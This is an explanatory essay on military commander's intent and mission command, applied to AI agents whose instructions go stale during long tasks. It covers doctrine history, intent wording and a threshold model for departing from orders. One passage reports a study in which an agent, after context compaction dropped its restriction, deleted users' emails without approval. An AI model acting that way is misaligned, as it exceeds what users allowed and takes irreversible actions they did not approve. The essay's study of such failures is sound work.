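# Commander's intent and mission command as remedies for stale instructions

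## Why do instructions go stale, and what is a statement of intent meant to do about it?

Commander's intent is a short statement of what a military operation is for and how things should stand when it ends. Commanders include it in their orders so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits or they lose contact with headquarters. It is part of a wider approach called mission command, in which commanders state the result they want and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Both address an old problem: one person writes an instruction, and another carries it out later, when the situation may have changed. People who give AI systems jobs lasting hours or days now face the same problem.

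Suppose a battalion, several hundred soldiers in a handful of companies, has to cross a river at dawn. Its commander sends one company ahead the evening before with orders to hold the bridge. During the night the commander learns of an undefended ford four kilometres upstream and takes the battalion across there instead. Nobody can tell the company about the change because its radio is dead.

At dawn the company's captain sees friendly vehicles climbing the far bank upstream. A captain who knows only the task has two poor choices. The company can stay and perhaps lose people defending a crossing that nobody will use, or it can leave on a guess that the bridge no longer matters. That guess could be wrong, because an order to hold a bridge fits many plans. The commander may, for example, want it for next week's supplies.

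Now suppose the order was to hold the bridge so that the battalion can cross at dawn. The captain can work out that the bridge has lost most of its value and that the battalion now needs a safe crossing at the ford. The company might march upstream to cover the ford, leave a platoon at the bridge in case the ford fails, or stay put and make enough noise to keep the enemy's attention on the bridge. The captain still has to choose among these options, but can use the purpose to rule out many others.

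A different purpose would reverse the answer. *Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, also uses the example of a bridge, which a unit must control to stop the enemy escaping over the river. A company with that purpose should stay where it is, whatever it sees upstream.

The captain had to see the vehicles as well as know the purpose. In thick fog, the company would have gone on guarding the wrong crossing even with a perfect statement of intent.

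### The vocabulary

Armies have fairly settled words for the parts of this case.

| Term | Plain meaning | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A message in which a superior gives a subordinate instructions | Everything the battalion commander sent the captain |
| Task | The action, sometimes with a time and place | Hold the bridge |
| Purpose | The reason for the action | So that the battalion can cross at dawn |
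| End state | The conditions that should hold when the work ends | The battalion is on the far bank and fit to fight |
| Commander's intent | A short statement of purpose and end state, to guide action when the plan fails | "I want the whole battalion over the river by sunrise, ready to fight on the other side" |
| Mission order | An order that states the result and leaves the method to the subordinate | "Secure us a crossing", with nothing about where to put the machine guns |
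| Mission command | The approach to command that delegates decisions to subordinates acting within the intent | The captain moves upstream without permission, and the commander expected as much |

These meanings follow the U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019). The U.S. Marine Corps uses "intent" more narrowly, for the reason behind a task, and ranks that reason above the task because it lasts longer.

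A statement of intent should last longer than an instruction, mostly because it depends on fewer facts. "Hold the bridge" is a good instruction only while the bridge stands and the battalion is heading for it. "Get the battalion across" still applies if either condition fails. Intent can also expire. If a higher headquarters calls off the offensive overnight, neither the purpose nor the task still applies.

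### Three ways an order goes stale

A stale instruction is one that was right when the commander gave it but no longer serves its purpose, because the situation has changed. This can happen in three ways, and each requires something different of the subordinate.

Sometimes events make the task impossible while the purpose can still be achieved. If the enemy blows up the bridge at midnight, the company can no longer hold it but can still look for a ford or boats.

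Sometimes the subordinate finishes early and the order doesn't cover what comes next. The company finds the bridge undefended and takes it within minutes. An empty ridge on the far side overlooks the crossing. Knowing that the battalion is coming gives the captain a good reason to take the ridge too, one that the task alone doesn't give.

Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point, and David Woods, who studied how people control complex systems, ran an experiment with US Army battalions. They gave company commanders problems of these two types, a blocked mission and an unexpected success (*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, 2000).

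Finally, the task may still be feasible but have become pointless or harmful. If the battalion fords the river upstream, the company no longer has a reason to hold the bridge. Holding it becomes harmful if the battalion then comes down the far bank in half-light and the company, still guarding the bridge, fires on the battalion.

A company can easily tell when its task is blocked, such as when a bridge it needs has been destroyed. If it finishes early, someone will eventually question why it has time to spare. But a company can carry out a task flawlessly after the task has stopped serving its purpose, and the captain will discover the problem only by comparing the task with the purpose. In principle, a stated purpose is therefore most useful in this case. Departing from the order also takes the most nerve here, because the captain could simply have obeyed it.

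### Stale orders and incomplete ones

An incomplete instruction lacks something necessary from the start, so it can fail even if the situation doesn't change. For example, the battalion commander might forget to tell the company what signal identifies friendly troops in the dark.

A stale instruction would have worked if nothing had changed after it was written, whereas an incomplete one would have failed anyway. A more careful author can fix an incomplete instruction by adding what is missing, but adding detail does little against staleness and can make it worse, because each extra detail is another thing that can go out of date.

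A known purpose helps both when instructions are incomplete and when they go stale, which may be why writers on the subject tend not to distinguish the two problems. Shattuck and Woods describe plans as "underspecified and brittle", and quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's remark that instructions refer to circumstances "they never fully specify". They also cite a 1987 field study of technicians working with an expert system, a program that guided them through faults. The correct route to a solution departed from the prepared procedure in 78% of cases. The explanation given is that designers could not foresee every local condition, so the figure is evidence of how incomplete procedures are, but little evidence of how often good instructions go stale.

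The difference between incomplete and stale instructions matters for AI in particular, because much of the research on AI agents tests incomplete ones. Experimenters leave a gap in the brief and watch how the agent fills it, so no written instruction conflicts with the purpose. An agent with a stale instruction has to disregard an explicit direction to do the wrong thing, and being good at filling gaps doesn't necessarily make it good at that.

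### The remote supervisor

Shattuck and Woods generalize the captain's predicament. In armies, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, a remote supervisor controls a process through local actors. The supervisor has a wider view and knows the goals of the whole system, while the local actors see their part of the process directly and are the only ones who can act on it. So the supervisor sends them plans and procedures in advance, which prove inadequate when local conditions differ from what the supervisor expected.

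In their schematic version, the supervisor assumes that the system will be in state S1 at time T and prescribes procedure P. At time T, the system is instead in state S2, and P may not apply. The local actors must then adapt P using their understanding of what the supervisor wanted.

Subordinates can make two opposite mistakes when events no longer fit their instructions. In studies of nuclear plants, Woods and two colleagues found that some operators kept following the rules by rote, while others adapted but lacked the knowledge or guidance to do it well. A captain makes the first mistake by continuing to hold a useless bridge, and the second by leaving it on a guess. A statement of intent addresses both by giving the subordinate grounds for departing from the plan and a direction in which to depart. Shattuck and Woods call this "imparting presence", meaning that the subordinate should respond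 as the supervisor would on seeing the same scene.

With a working radio, the battalion could have solved its problem in one call, and where contact is quick and easy, improving communication may well be a better remedy than stating intent. Shattuck and Woods give two reasons for not relying on communication. When something unexpected happens, the supervisor needs information from the local actors just when they are busiest. And a supervisor who tries to manage every local situation soon loses sight of the whole. They borrow a distinction from the military historian Martin van Creveld, for whom an organisation short of information can either process more of it or arrange to work with less. Stating intent is a way of working with less.

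Giving local actors freedom to decide makes coordination harder. If that freedom is complete, their efforts will fit together only by luck. For example, a company that marches upstream on its own initiative may walk into the battalion's own artillery fire.

A badly written statement of intent can also go stale. Shattuck's article for fellow officers, *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, reprints one by a brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center in California. Most of it describes method: which hill the light infantry should secure, between which lines on the map the brigade should destroy the leading enemy battalion, and into which approach it should push the enemy's advance guard. Any of these steps could fail during the battle. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked what the mission was, and the brigade commander replied that unless this unit got its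 part right, the task force behind it would not get through. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably the clearer statement of intent. It would probably have stayed useful for longer too, because it applied whichever hill the enemy turned out to be on.

Shattuck and Woods describe the written statement as a path, which is no help to someone who meets an obstacle nobody planned for. They want intent to define a space of acceptable solutions and let the local actor choose any solution within it.

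### The same problem for AI agents

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an AI agent as a language model using tools in a loop. The agent carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step the model works from its instructions, a record of its earlier steps, and whatever the tools have returned. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Long tasks exceed this limit. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that single runs on some demanding tests produce several hundred thousand tokens (word fragments), more than many models can hold. The usual solution is context compaction, in which the software around the model replaces the earlier text with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory*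 (2026) points out that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps.

The person who briefs such an agent is a remote supervisor. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, covers tasks that take days or weeks, and one of its headings is "The world moves on while you wait". Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) covers agents that run indefinitely, across many sessions. If nobody is watching, someone who writes a brief on Monday for work the agent does on Thursday is in the battalion commander's position, even with a perfect connection.

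Instructions already go stale in software projects, many of which keep an instruction file that coding agents read at the start of every session. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, define a stale instruction as a line that was correct until a later change to the code contradicted it. In one of their examples, the instruction file for a program called pyflow listed a command for running certain tests. In July 2026 the developers moved those tests to another folder, but the old command stayed in the file through two further edits. The task is blocked, but its purpose is still reachable because the tests exist and an agent can find them. Such lines seem to be common. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey in which an automatic checker flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 projects.

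*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains well why these lines are dangerous. For example, a file may tell agents to use the command "print" for progress messages. The line is phrased as an order, but it describes how the project's code looked when the line was written. When the team switches to another method, the description becomes false, but the line still reads as an order. An agent can still obey it, and will then write code that no longer matches the rest. "Hold the bridge" had the same flaw, because it relied on an unstated assumption about where the battalion would cross.

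Compaction can also make an agent lose an instruction that is complete and still valid. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the restriction. A statement of purpose is also text in the context window, so writing it once at the top of a brief does not guarantee that the agent still has it a day later.

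It is hard to tell how often agents fail because circumstances have changed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counts only 35 reports (0.5%) of agents failing to adapt as circumstances changed, compared with 863 (13.0%) of agents breaking an explicit instruction. That ratio is a reason for caution about encouraging agents to depart from their orders more readily. But users can report only what they notice. When Mehtiyev and colleagues had an agent fix a bug in pyflow with the old test command still in the file, it ran the command, which no longer worked, and needed two more attempts to check its work, but it delivered a correct fix, so its user would have had nothing to complain about.

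## What does mission command ask of commanders and subordinates, and where did it come from?

The duty to depart from an order that no longer fits comes mainly from the Prussian army, which developed the idea in the nineteenth century. The American army has since borrowed it from the Germans twice. Under the current American version, commanders must explain what they want and accept some risk, and subordinates must act, within limits, when their orders stop making sense.

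### From Prussia to the Cold War

The U.S. Army traces mission command to Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and, later, Helmuth von Moltke came to believe that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would handle surprises better if they had the authority to act on what they saw.

In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the historian David Stahel dates the origin of mission command half a century later. He follows the German scholar Stephan Leistenschneider, who treats Scharnhorst's reforms as only preparation and an order of December 1858 from Prince William, Prussia's new regent, as the decisive step. The order was largely about training. William warned that superiors who step in too early spoil their juniors' enjoyment of the service and keep them from ever learning independence.

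Breech-loading rifles soon made the battlefield far deadlier, and infantry could no longer fight in dense columns. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* summarises General Sigismund von Schlichting's argument for how the army should adapt. Company officers could not closely control soldiers spread out in ever thinner firing lines, so the army should give each unit a clear task and leave the details to its leader.

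Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, made the best-known argument, that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Each major battle creates a new situation, and commanders have to decide afresh. Moltke still calculated the opening moves of a campaign in detail, because an army can largely control how it mobilises and gathers its forces. After that, he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He also thought the benefit of constant personal intervention was "largely illusory", since a commander who does other people's work soon has more than anyone could finish. Shattuck and Woods made much the same point about remote supervisors more than a century later.

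Many Prussian officers disagreed. The so-called normal-tacticians, among them the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted binding standard procedures. Modern attacks were complicated, and they feared that an army of independent-minded captains would never concentrate its mass and firepower in one place. Stahel considers this worry reasonable. But the army sided with the reformers in its field manual of 1888, and again in 1906 after studying the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. The name *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", appeared only in the 1890s. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023) credits a Russian general, Karl Woide, with the first book on the concept, in 1895.

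Historians who have studied how far German officers followed the doctrine in practice are less enthusiastic than its admirers, who call it the finest command philosophy in military history. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* describes the admirers' view as widely held. On the eve of a major battle against France in 1870, one Prussian general wrote that he kept having to tell his subordinates to act independently. Jonathan Boff argues in Task & Purpose that mission command in the First World War was a fiction from the divisional level upwards, where command swung between delegation and micromanagement.

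For the Second World War, Stahel relies on Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions and found little independent action at the lower levels. Senior officers had better radios and led from the front, so they could direct their subordinates closely. In 1944 the head of training for a reserve army put deviation from orders at 5% and adherence at 95%. Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive, which may have left less room for initiative, and the 1944 figures look more like a rule of thumb than a count. Even if accurate, the figures need not count against the doctrine, because a subordinate who follows it will obey most orders if most still fit when they are carried out.

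Sigg found the opposite fault among senior German commanders, who insisted on their freedom and often used it to go against the intent of their orders. Some justified doing what they preferred by saying they were following the order "to destroy the enemy", which was broad enough to cover almost any attack.

The American army first took up the idea through Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas who had studied German methods in the 1890s. Its 1905 field regulations include a rule meant to prevent stale instructions. Where orders take a long time to arrive, "during which the situation may change, detailed instructions are to be avoided". The writer of such orders should stress the objective and leave the means open.

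The Army then largely forgot this. Patterson, in *Commander's Intent* (1995), traces the loss to the years after 1945, when Army doctrine writers turned to nuclear war and lost familiarity with their earlier manuals. In Vietnam, helicopters let battalion, brigade and division commanders circle above a single company in a firefight and direct it by radio. Officers called this the "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". As with the German radios, senior officers who could see and talk to their subordinates tended to stop delegating.

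Intent returned in the U.S. Army's 1982 operations manual, when planners expected to fight a larger Soviet force in Europe. Huba Wass de Czege, the officer who drafted the definition, took it from West German doctrine of the time. Patterson thinks he did not know that the U.S. Army had once had its own version. The British Army adopted mission command in the same decade, largely under Nigel Bagnall, who commanded its corps in Germany and later became its professional head. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the* describes both adoptions as part of a wider pattern in which many Western armies studied the early German victories after 1945 and concluded that this way of commanding had been central to them.

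### Why the U.S. Army narrowed the term in 2019

When the U.S. Army first amended its 2008 operations manual, it replaced the phrase "command and control" with "mission command". Roosevelt reported in *Army Doctrine Change Reflects Commander-Centric Operations* that the Army made the change because the new phrase put people in charge rather than technology.

The change backfired. By 2012 the Army was using "mission command" for a philosophy of delegation, for a category of staff work and equipment that it called a warfighting function, and for the computer systems that supported that function. People often used the phrase to mean ordinary command and control, and leaders of different generations came to expect different things from it. The Army concluded that using the label so broadly had eroded the importance of the philosophy.

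In 2019 the U.S. Army separated command and control from mission command again. *Command and control* now means the exercise of authority over assigned forces, which every commander does all the time. *Mission command* is the Army's approach to command and control, and its definition ends with the words "appropriate to the situation". The manual's title changed accordingly, from *Mission Command* in the 2012 edition to *Mission Command: Command and Control of Army Forces* in the 2019 edition. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) adds a practical motive, which is that the other American services and the allies had gone on using "command and control".

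The July 2019 edition still appears to be in force in December 2026. The Army has since revised other doctrine, including its main operations manual in March 2025 (U.S. Army, *Army adapts doctrine force-wide*). The Army's vice chief of staff calls for doctrine, training and education to follow a new approach to warfighting (U.S. Army, *How the Army Fights*, October 2026), so a revision may be coming.

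### The parts of an intent statement

The U.S. Army leaves the format of a statement of intent to the commander but says it may include a purpose, key tasks and an end state.

The purpose in a statement of intent is wider than the reason attached to the mission. An Army mission already includes a reason, as in "hold the bridge so that the battalion can cross at dawn". The battalion's statement of intent should explain why the battalion is crossing. The captain holding the bridge will need that wider reason if the crossing becomes pointless.

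Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground or having some effect on the enemy. They are not tied to any particular unit. The Army wants commanders to give each task a purpose, so that subordinates can use the tasks to decide what to do when the plan has failed or an opportunity appears. The end state describes how the force should be positioned in relation to the enemy, the ground and nearby civilians when the operation ends.

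For the battalion at the river, an invented example might read:

> The brigade needs a foothold on the far bank before the enemy's reserves arrive this afternoon. We must gain a crossing our vehicles can use, keep the enemy from firing on it while we are exposed, and take the high ground beyond so the brigade can follow. At the end, the whole battalion is across and fit to fight, the enemy cannot reach the crossing with direct fire, and the villagers can use their road.

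The statement never mentions the bridge, so it is still good after the commander learns about the ford.

The Army considers a statement of intent probably too long if it runs past a brief paragraph. Commanders should write it themselves. The manual quotes William Slim, a British field marshal of the Second World War, who left the drafting of his operation orders to others but always wrote the intention himself. Commanders should also deliver the statement face to face when they can, so that listeners can clear up doubts.

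Soldiers two echelons (levels of command) down should be able to understand and remember the statement of the commander's intent without the order in front of them. A battalion commander therefore writes for the platoons as well as for the companies that contain them. In *Commander's Intent Defined*, an article for Marine officers, Ettore pictures a young lieutenant who has to take over a rifle company in the middle of a fight, and argues that the intent is the most important thing for that lieutenant to remember.

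Intents also nest, a term Patterson traces to General William DePuy. Each commander's intent should fit inside the intent of the commander two levels up. The captain at the bridge should know the brigade's purpose as well as the battalion's. If the battalion's purpose no longer applies, the captain can act on the brigade's, provided that it still applies.

Nesting can also make statements longer. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer writes that observers at an Army training centre in Germany saw company commanders try to mirror everything in the intents of the two headquarters above them and end up reading out long briefings. Dotterer recommends finishing one sentence instead: "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must..."

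### The argument over key tasks and method

American officers have argued since 1982 about how much of the plan belongs in the commander's intent statement. *Initiative and Intent* (Ryan, 1997) and *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent* (Leakey, 2015) record how often the Army changed its position.

| Date | What the Army put in the statement |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Purpose, expected results and, in broad terms, the method |
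| 1993 | Purpose and end state |
| 1997 | Key tasks and end state; wider purpose optional; method and risk excluded |
| March 2010 | End state, with purpose optional; key tasks removed |
| May 2012 | Wider purpose, key tasks and end state |
| July 2019 | Purpose, key tasks and end state, in whatever format suits |

The official manuals don't fully describe how officers wrote statements of commander's intent. While the 1993 definition was in force, the Army's staff college taught officers to include purpose, method, end state and acceptable risk, and most commanders in the field did so. Many used the "method" part to summarise their plan. L. D. Holder, a senior general, found the resulting statements long and unfocused and had the 1997 text written to stop this.

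Ryan makes the best case for keeping method out of the commander's intent, by asking what a subordinate needs to know in different kinds of trouble. Suppose a force is about to breach an obstacle, such as a minefield, by cutting a path through it under fire. One unit will cut the path, another will give covering fire and a third will attack through the gap. If the cutting unit is late, the covering unit can take over its job if it knows how the parts of the plan fit together. So method is useful when part of a plan fails, but the order already covers it in the *concept of operations*, which describes how the units will work together.

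If a large enemy force appears on the flank, or the leading unit finds a way around the obstacle, knowledge of the plan is little use because nobody is going to carry it out. Subordinates then need to know the overall purpose and the results that matter most, which Ryan wants the statement of intent to supply. By that test, the 1997 definition was sound, except that it made a serious mistake in leaving the wider purpose optional.

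Ryan also objects to the word "task". Officers use it for narrow jobs such as "seize" or "block", and are likely to write key tasks just as narrowly. A commander might list them as breaching the defences, destroying the enemy's reserve and passing the main attack through. Ryan would rather the commander say that the main attack must have an open flank through which to reach the enemy's rear, and that the enemy must be unable to counterattack from the west. This wording still applies if the defences don't need to be breached.

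*The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* (Downes, 1993) argues that a Marine commander's statement of intent should describe what the commander means to do to the enemy and how that will make the enemy behave. It should not suggest how to do anything. Because the intended effect usually outlasts the mission and the tasks, the paper concludes that Marines' main objective should be to support the intent rather than to complete the mission.

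Ettore reports that the Marine Corps University, by contrast, adopted a definition that required an end state but not a purpose. Yet both of Ettore's model statements include a purpose. One calls for destroying the enemy's radar at a given place "in order to prevent early detection" of later air attacks. If the enemy moves the radar overnight, the location in the statement is out of date, but the Marines can still act on the purpose of preventing early detection.

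Leakey, who taught tactics at the Army's staff college, writes that commanders had made their lists of key tasks so long that staffs could not tell what was "key", and many took the list for a prescribed plan. But Leakey says that removing key tasks in 2010 left the commander's intent with only an optional purpose and a "cookie cutter" end state. This gave subordinate commanders almost nothing to plan with when they had to start from an early warning order, as they often do. Leakey would replace key tasks with an "Approach", a short list of efforts with a reason for each.

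A reader who replied to Leakey's article as "Sparapet" doubted that a wider purpose helps much either. The wider purpose of the 1944 Normandy landings was presumably to defeat the Nazi regime, but knowing this would not have helped a battalion on a beach.

None of these writers tested one wording against another. They argue from experience of staff work and training exercises, and their advice conflicts. Instructions about method go stale quickly. A very broad purpose hardly goes stale, but it also rules out very little, which suited the German generals. Key tasks worded as results are more specific than a broad purpose and last longer than instructions about method, which is probably why the Army restored them.

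### The seven principles

A good statement of intent is one of seven principles of mission command in the U.S. Army's manual, and the Army does not expect it to work without the other six.

The first is **competence**, which commanders and subordinates acquire through training, education and experience. Commanders are supposed to keep assessing their subordinates' competence. A commander who doubts a captain's skill should delegate less to that captain.

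Mission command requires **mutual trust** between commanders and subordinates. Subordinates take the initiative more readily when they expect the commander to back them afterwards, and commanders delegate more to people whose judgment they have seen. If one company leaves its position, neighbouring companies also need to trust its captain enough to adjust without waiting for headquarters to explain. Units that have just met can at first base their trust on the assumption that everyone learned the same doctrine.

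**Shared understanding** covers the situation, the purpose and the problem to be solved, but people need not agree on a solution. The Army calls this understanding perishable, so commanders have to keep renewing it as events change. The Army's model is an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. In his reply, Sherman added that he must keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Armies now call a subordinate's account of his plan, given before acting, a backbrief. Grant could tell from the reply that Sherman understood how his campaign served the others.

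**Commander's intent** comes fourth and **mission orders** fifth. **Disciplined initiative** is the duty to depart from an order that no longer fits the situation, within the limits of the commander's intent.

The last principle, **risk acceptance**, places a heavy burden on the commander, because subordinates who act on their own judgment will sometimes be wrong. The Army tells commanders to accept good-faith mistakes in training, before lives depend on the outcome. It distinguishes an accepted risk, which the commander has estimated and reduced as far as possible, from a gamble taken without reasonable information. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they still answer for what subordinates do with that authority.

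### A detailed order and a mission order

Most of this becomes visible in how a commander writes an order. Here are two invented orders for the company at the river.

| | Detailed order | Mission order |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Leave at 21:00 by the mill track, reach the bridge by 23:30 and hold it | Secure a crossing that the battalion's vehicles can use by 05:00 |
| Why | Not stated | So that the battalion is on the far bank by sunrise, ready to fight |
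| How | First platoon on the east bank, second on the west, machine guns beside the toll house | The captain decides |
| What others are doing | Our artillery will shell the road junction east of the bridge from 04:30 to 04:45 | The same |
| Recognition signal | Two green flares | The same |

If the enemy destroys the bridge, the detailed order becomes a list of positions around a ruin, while the mission order still applies.

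The last two rows are the same because a mission order is a way of writing the standard order, not simply a short order. It keeps the instructions units need to avoid getting in each other's way. The Army asks for as few of these coordinating instructions as possible, and commanders should leave out anything that the unit's standing procedures already cover. Maps should give enough reference points for units to tell each other where they are when they leave the plan.

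These coordinating details can go stale too. If a captain moves the company upstream, it is no longer where the gunners expect it to be.

The Army expects commanders to keep supervising after they issue a mission order, checking on subordinates and redirecting them when necessary. In training, it wants commanders to let subordinates work out their own solutions unless serious trouble threatens.

### When to depart from an order

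The Army expects subordinates to follow their orders and the plan until they realise that these no longer suit the situation, which might happen because of an unforeseen enemy move, a new threat or an unusually good opportunity. They are then required, not just allowed, to act on their own initiative. Subordinates who have no orders must do the same.

Before acting, the subordinate should consider at least whether the action will further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. For example, a captain's idea may be excellent for one company but ruin the timing of three others.

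Whether a subordinate can consult the commander before departing from an order depends mainly on urgency. With time and a working radio, the subordinate should describe the new situation and recommend a course of action, so the commander can consider the effect on other units and arrange support. If contact is impossible or the opportunity is about to vanish, the subordinate must depart from the order without asking. A subordinate who is unsure whether to call or act should act, as long as the action stays within the commander's intent.

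This bias toward action is old. Under the U.S. Army's 1941 manual, officers faced more severe censure for inaction than for an error of judgment, and the German army also considered passivity worse than a wrong decision. Both rules were written for officers whose enemy would exploit any delay. They make less sense where waiting does little harm and a wrong action is hard to undo.

A subordinate who departs from an order without approval must still tell the commander about the new situation as soon as possible. In less urgent cases, the Army prefers subordinates to report what they intend to do and then carry on unless the commander explicitly forbids it. The commander has to listen for these reports, because silence counts as consent.

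The captain's radio is dead and the battalion is already crossing elsewhere, so both grounds for acting without permission apply. Covering the ford would clearly serve the commander's intent. The hard part is the risk to coordination, because the captain does not know what the artillery or the neighbouring companies are doing. Approaching the ford slowly, with the recognition signal ready, would reduce that risk.

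The commander's intent gives the captain freedom to act, but it also limits that freedom. Suppose the company, on its way upstream, discovers an enemy headquarters ten kilometres inland with hardly any guards. Attacking it might be a great success, but would leave the battalion's crossing uncovered. The battalion commander asked for a foothold on the far bank, and a raid inland does not serve that purpose, so the captain should report the headquarters and stay with the crossing.

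Other limits apply whatever the intent. Commanders reserve some decisions for themselves and should identify them in advance. The law of war and the rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force, bind everyone, and a subordinate cannot set them aside by citing the operation's purpose.

### Where the Army keeps tight control

A commander may have good reasons to delegate little, even when the intent is clear and the subordinate is capable. The Army asks commanders to give subordinates as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk allows, and to keep adjusting how much they give. They should consider the mission, the enemy, the terrain, the troops and time available, and the civilians in the area, as well as how closely units must synchronise, how well the unit has trained, how much people trust and understand each other, and how ambiguous the legal and ethical position is.

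Some operations call for tighter control because many units must act in a fixed sequence within a short time. The Army's examples are breaches that combine several kinds of troops, air assaults (helicopters landing soldiers near their objective), and river crossings ("wet gap crossings"). It places pursuing a beaten enemy and advancing to find the enemy at the other extreme. In those operations, units depend less on each other's timing, and opportunities may disappear while headquarters perfects a schedule.

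Control can also tighten and loosen within a single operation. An air assault needs precise timing while the helicopters are flying and landing, but much less once the soldiers are on the ground. Early champions of *Auftragstaktik* held a similar view. Stahel notes that Schlichting, although he argued against the normal-tacticians, warned against making independence an absolute law.

The battalion's river crossing is therefore one of the operations that the Army would control most closely. Its commander would have good reason to fix the order in which companies cross, the routes to the bank and the timing of the artillery, and to expect the captain to keep to them. But even in a tightly controlled operation, the Army requires subordinates to use their initiative when existing orders stop making sense, so that they deal with the unexpected and pursue the commander's intent. Misjudging that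 intent is riskier in such an operation, because so many other units are relying on them to be where the plan put them.

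## When should a known purpose beat the order as given?

The U.S. Army requires a captain to depart from an order once it no longer suits the situation. But captains can rarely be certain of that at the time, and it is harmful either to follow a stale order or to depart from a sound one. The right choice depends on how likely the order is to be stale, how good the captain's alternative would be, and how badly a departure would disrupt other people's plans.

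### The argument and its weak points

The case for letting a known purpose override an order has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An order names the best action for the situation the commander expected.
2. A purpose holds across more situations than any one action does.
3. The person on the spot sees the actual situation better than the commander does.
4. So, once the situation has changed, a person on the spot who knows the purpose can choose a better action than the one in the order.

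Commanders make mistakes, so an order may be poor even for the situation they expected. This strengthens the case for subordinates using their own judgment. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simple model in which a person gives a robot one order at a time and the robot decides whether to obey. If the person always orders the best action, the robot does best by always obeying. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers the person's preferences from the orders, and acts on those preferences, can do better on average than one that simply obeys. The proof requires the robot to have an accurate picture of the person. It also concerns mistaken orders rather than stale ones, because the person gives each order for the current situation.

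An order that seems senseless to a subordinate may also reflect facts the subordinate lacks. Perhaps the commander chose the bridge because the battalion's scouts had found mines at the ford, and did not tell the captain why.

Purposes usually outlast actions, but the ones that last longest give the least guidance, as the German generals showed with "destroy the enemy". Purposes also change, and language models do not reliably replace the old purpose with the new one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks into conversations in which the user revised or withdrew requests. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated material.

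The premise that subordinates see the situation better than their commander is only partly true. The U.S. Army says only that they "often" understand a battle better. A captain at a bridge is the best judge of whether it is still standing, but the commander usually knows more about the events elsewhere that determine whether anyone still needs it.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the subordinate judges well. Someone who knows the purpose still has to notice a real change, avoid imagining one that hasn't happened, and pick a good alternative. People will sometimes fail at each of these, so it helps to ask how often they can fail before obeying the order becomes the better policy.

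### A threshold for acting on intent

Suppose an operation either succeeds, which is worth V, or fails, which is worth nothing. Four other quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the order is stale. A stale order, if followed, yields nothing.
- q is the chance that a subordinate who acts on intent chooses rightly when the order is stale.
- e is the chance that this subordinate departs needlessly from a sound order, which wastes it.
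- c is the coordination cost of any departure, right or wrong.

A subordinate who always follows orders succeeds whenever the order is sound:

> Following orders = (1 − p)V

A subordinate who acts on intent loses some of those successes but rescues some stale orders, and pays c for each departure:

> Acting on intent = (1 − p)(1 − e)V + pqV − c[(1 − p)e + p]

Subtracting one from the other shows that acting on intent is better when

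> p(qV − c) > (1 − p)e(V + c)

The left side is what initiative gains on stale orders, and the right side is what it loses on sound ones.

If V = 1, e = 0.1 and c = 0.1, acting on intent is better when p is greater than 0.11/(q + 0.01). In Shattuck and Woods's experiment, company commanders matched their battalion commander's intent 34% of the time. With q = 0.34, more than about 31% of orders must be stale for acting on intent to be better. If subordinates choose rightly 80% of the time, the threshold drops to about 14%. These numbers are illustrative, since the values of e and c are invented and matching the commander is not quite the same as being right.

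Suppose 20 of 100 orders are stale. A captain who always obeys succeeds 80 times. One who acts on intent and judges well (q = 0.8) departs from all 20 stale orders and succeeds on 16 of them, but also departs from 8 of the 80 sound orders and fails on those, for 88 successes in total. Subtracting 0.1 successes for each of the 28 departures leaves 85.2. With q = 0.34, the same calculation gives 76, so this captain should have obeyed.

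The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Threshold for p if q = 0.34 | Threshold for p if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Half as many needless departures (e = 0.05) | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Departures disrupt others more (c = 0.3) | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| The subordinate notices only half of stale orders | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Following a stale order does harm (−1 instead of 0) | 0.08 | 0.06 |

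Needless departures from orders matter so much because most orders may well be sound. If only 5 orders in 100 are stale, a captain who mistakes one sound order in ten for a stale one will depart from 9 or 10 orders needlessly and from at most 5 with good reason.

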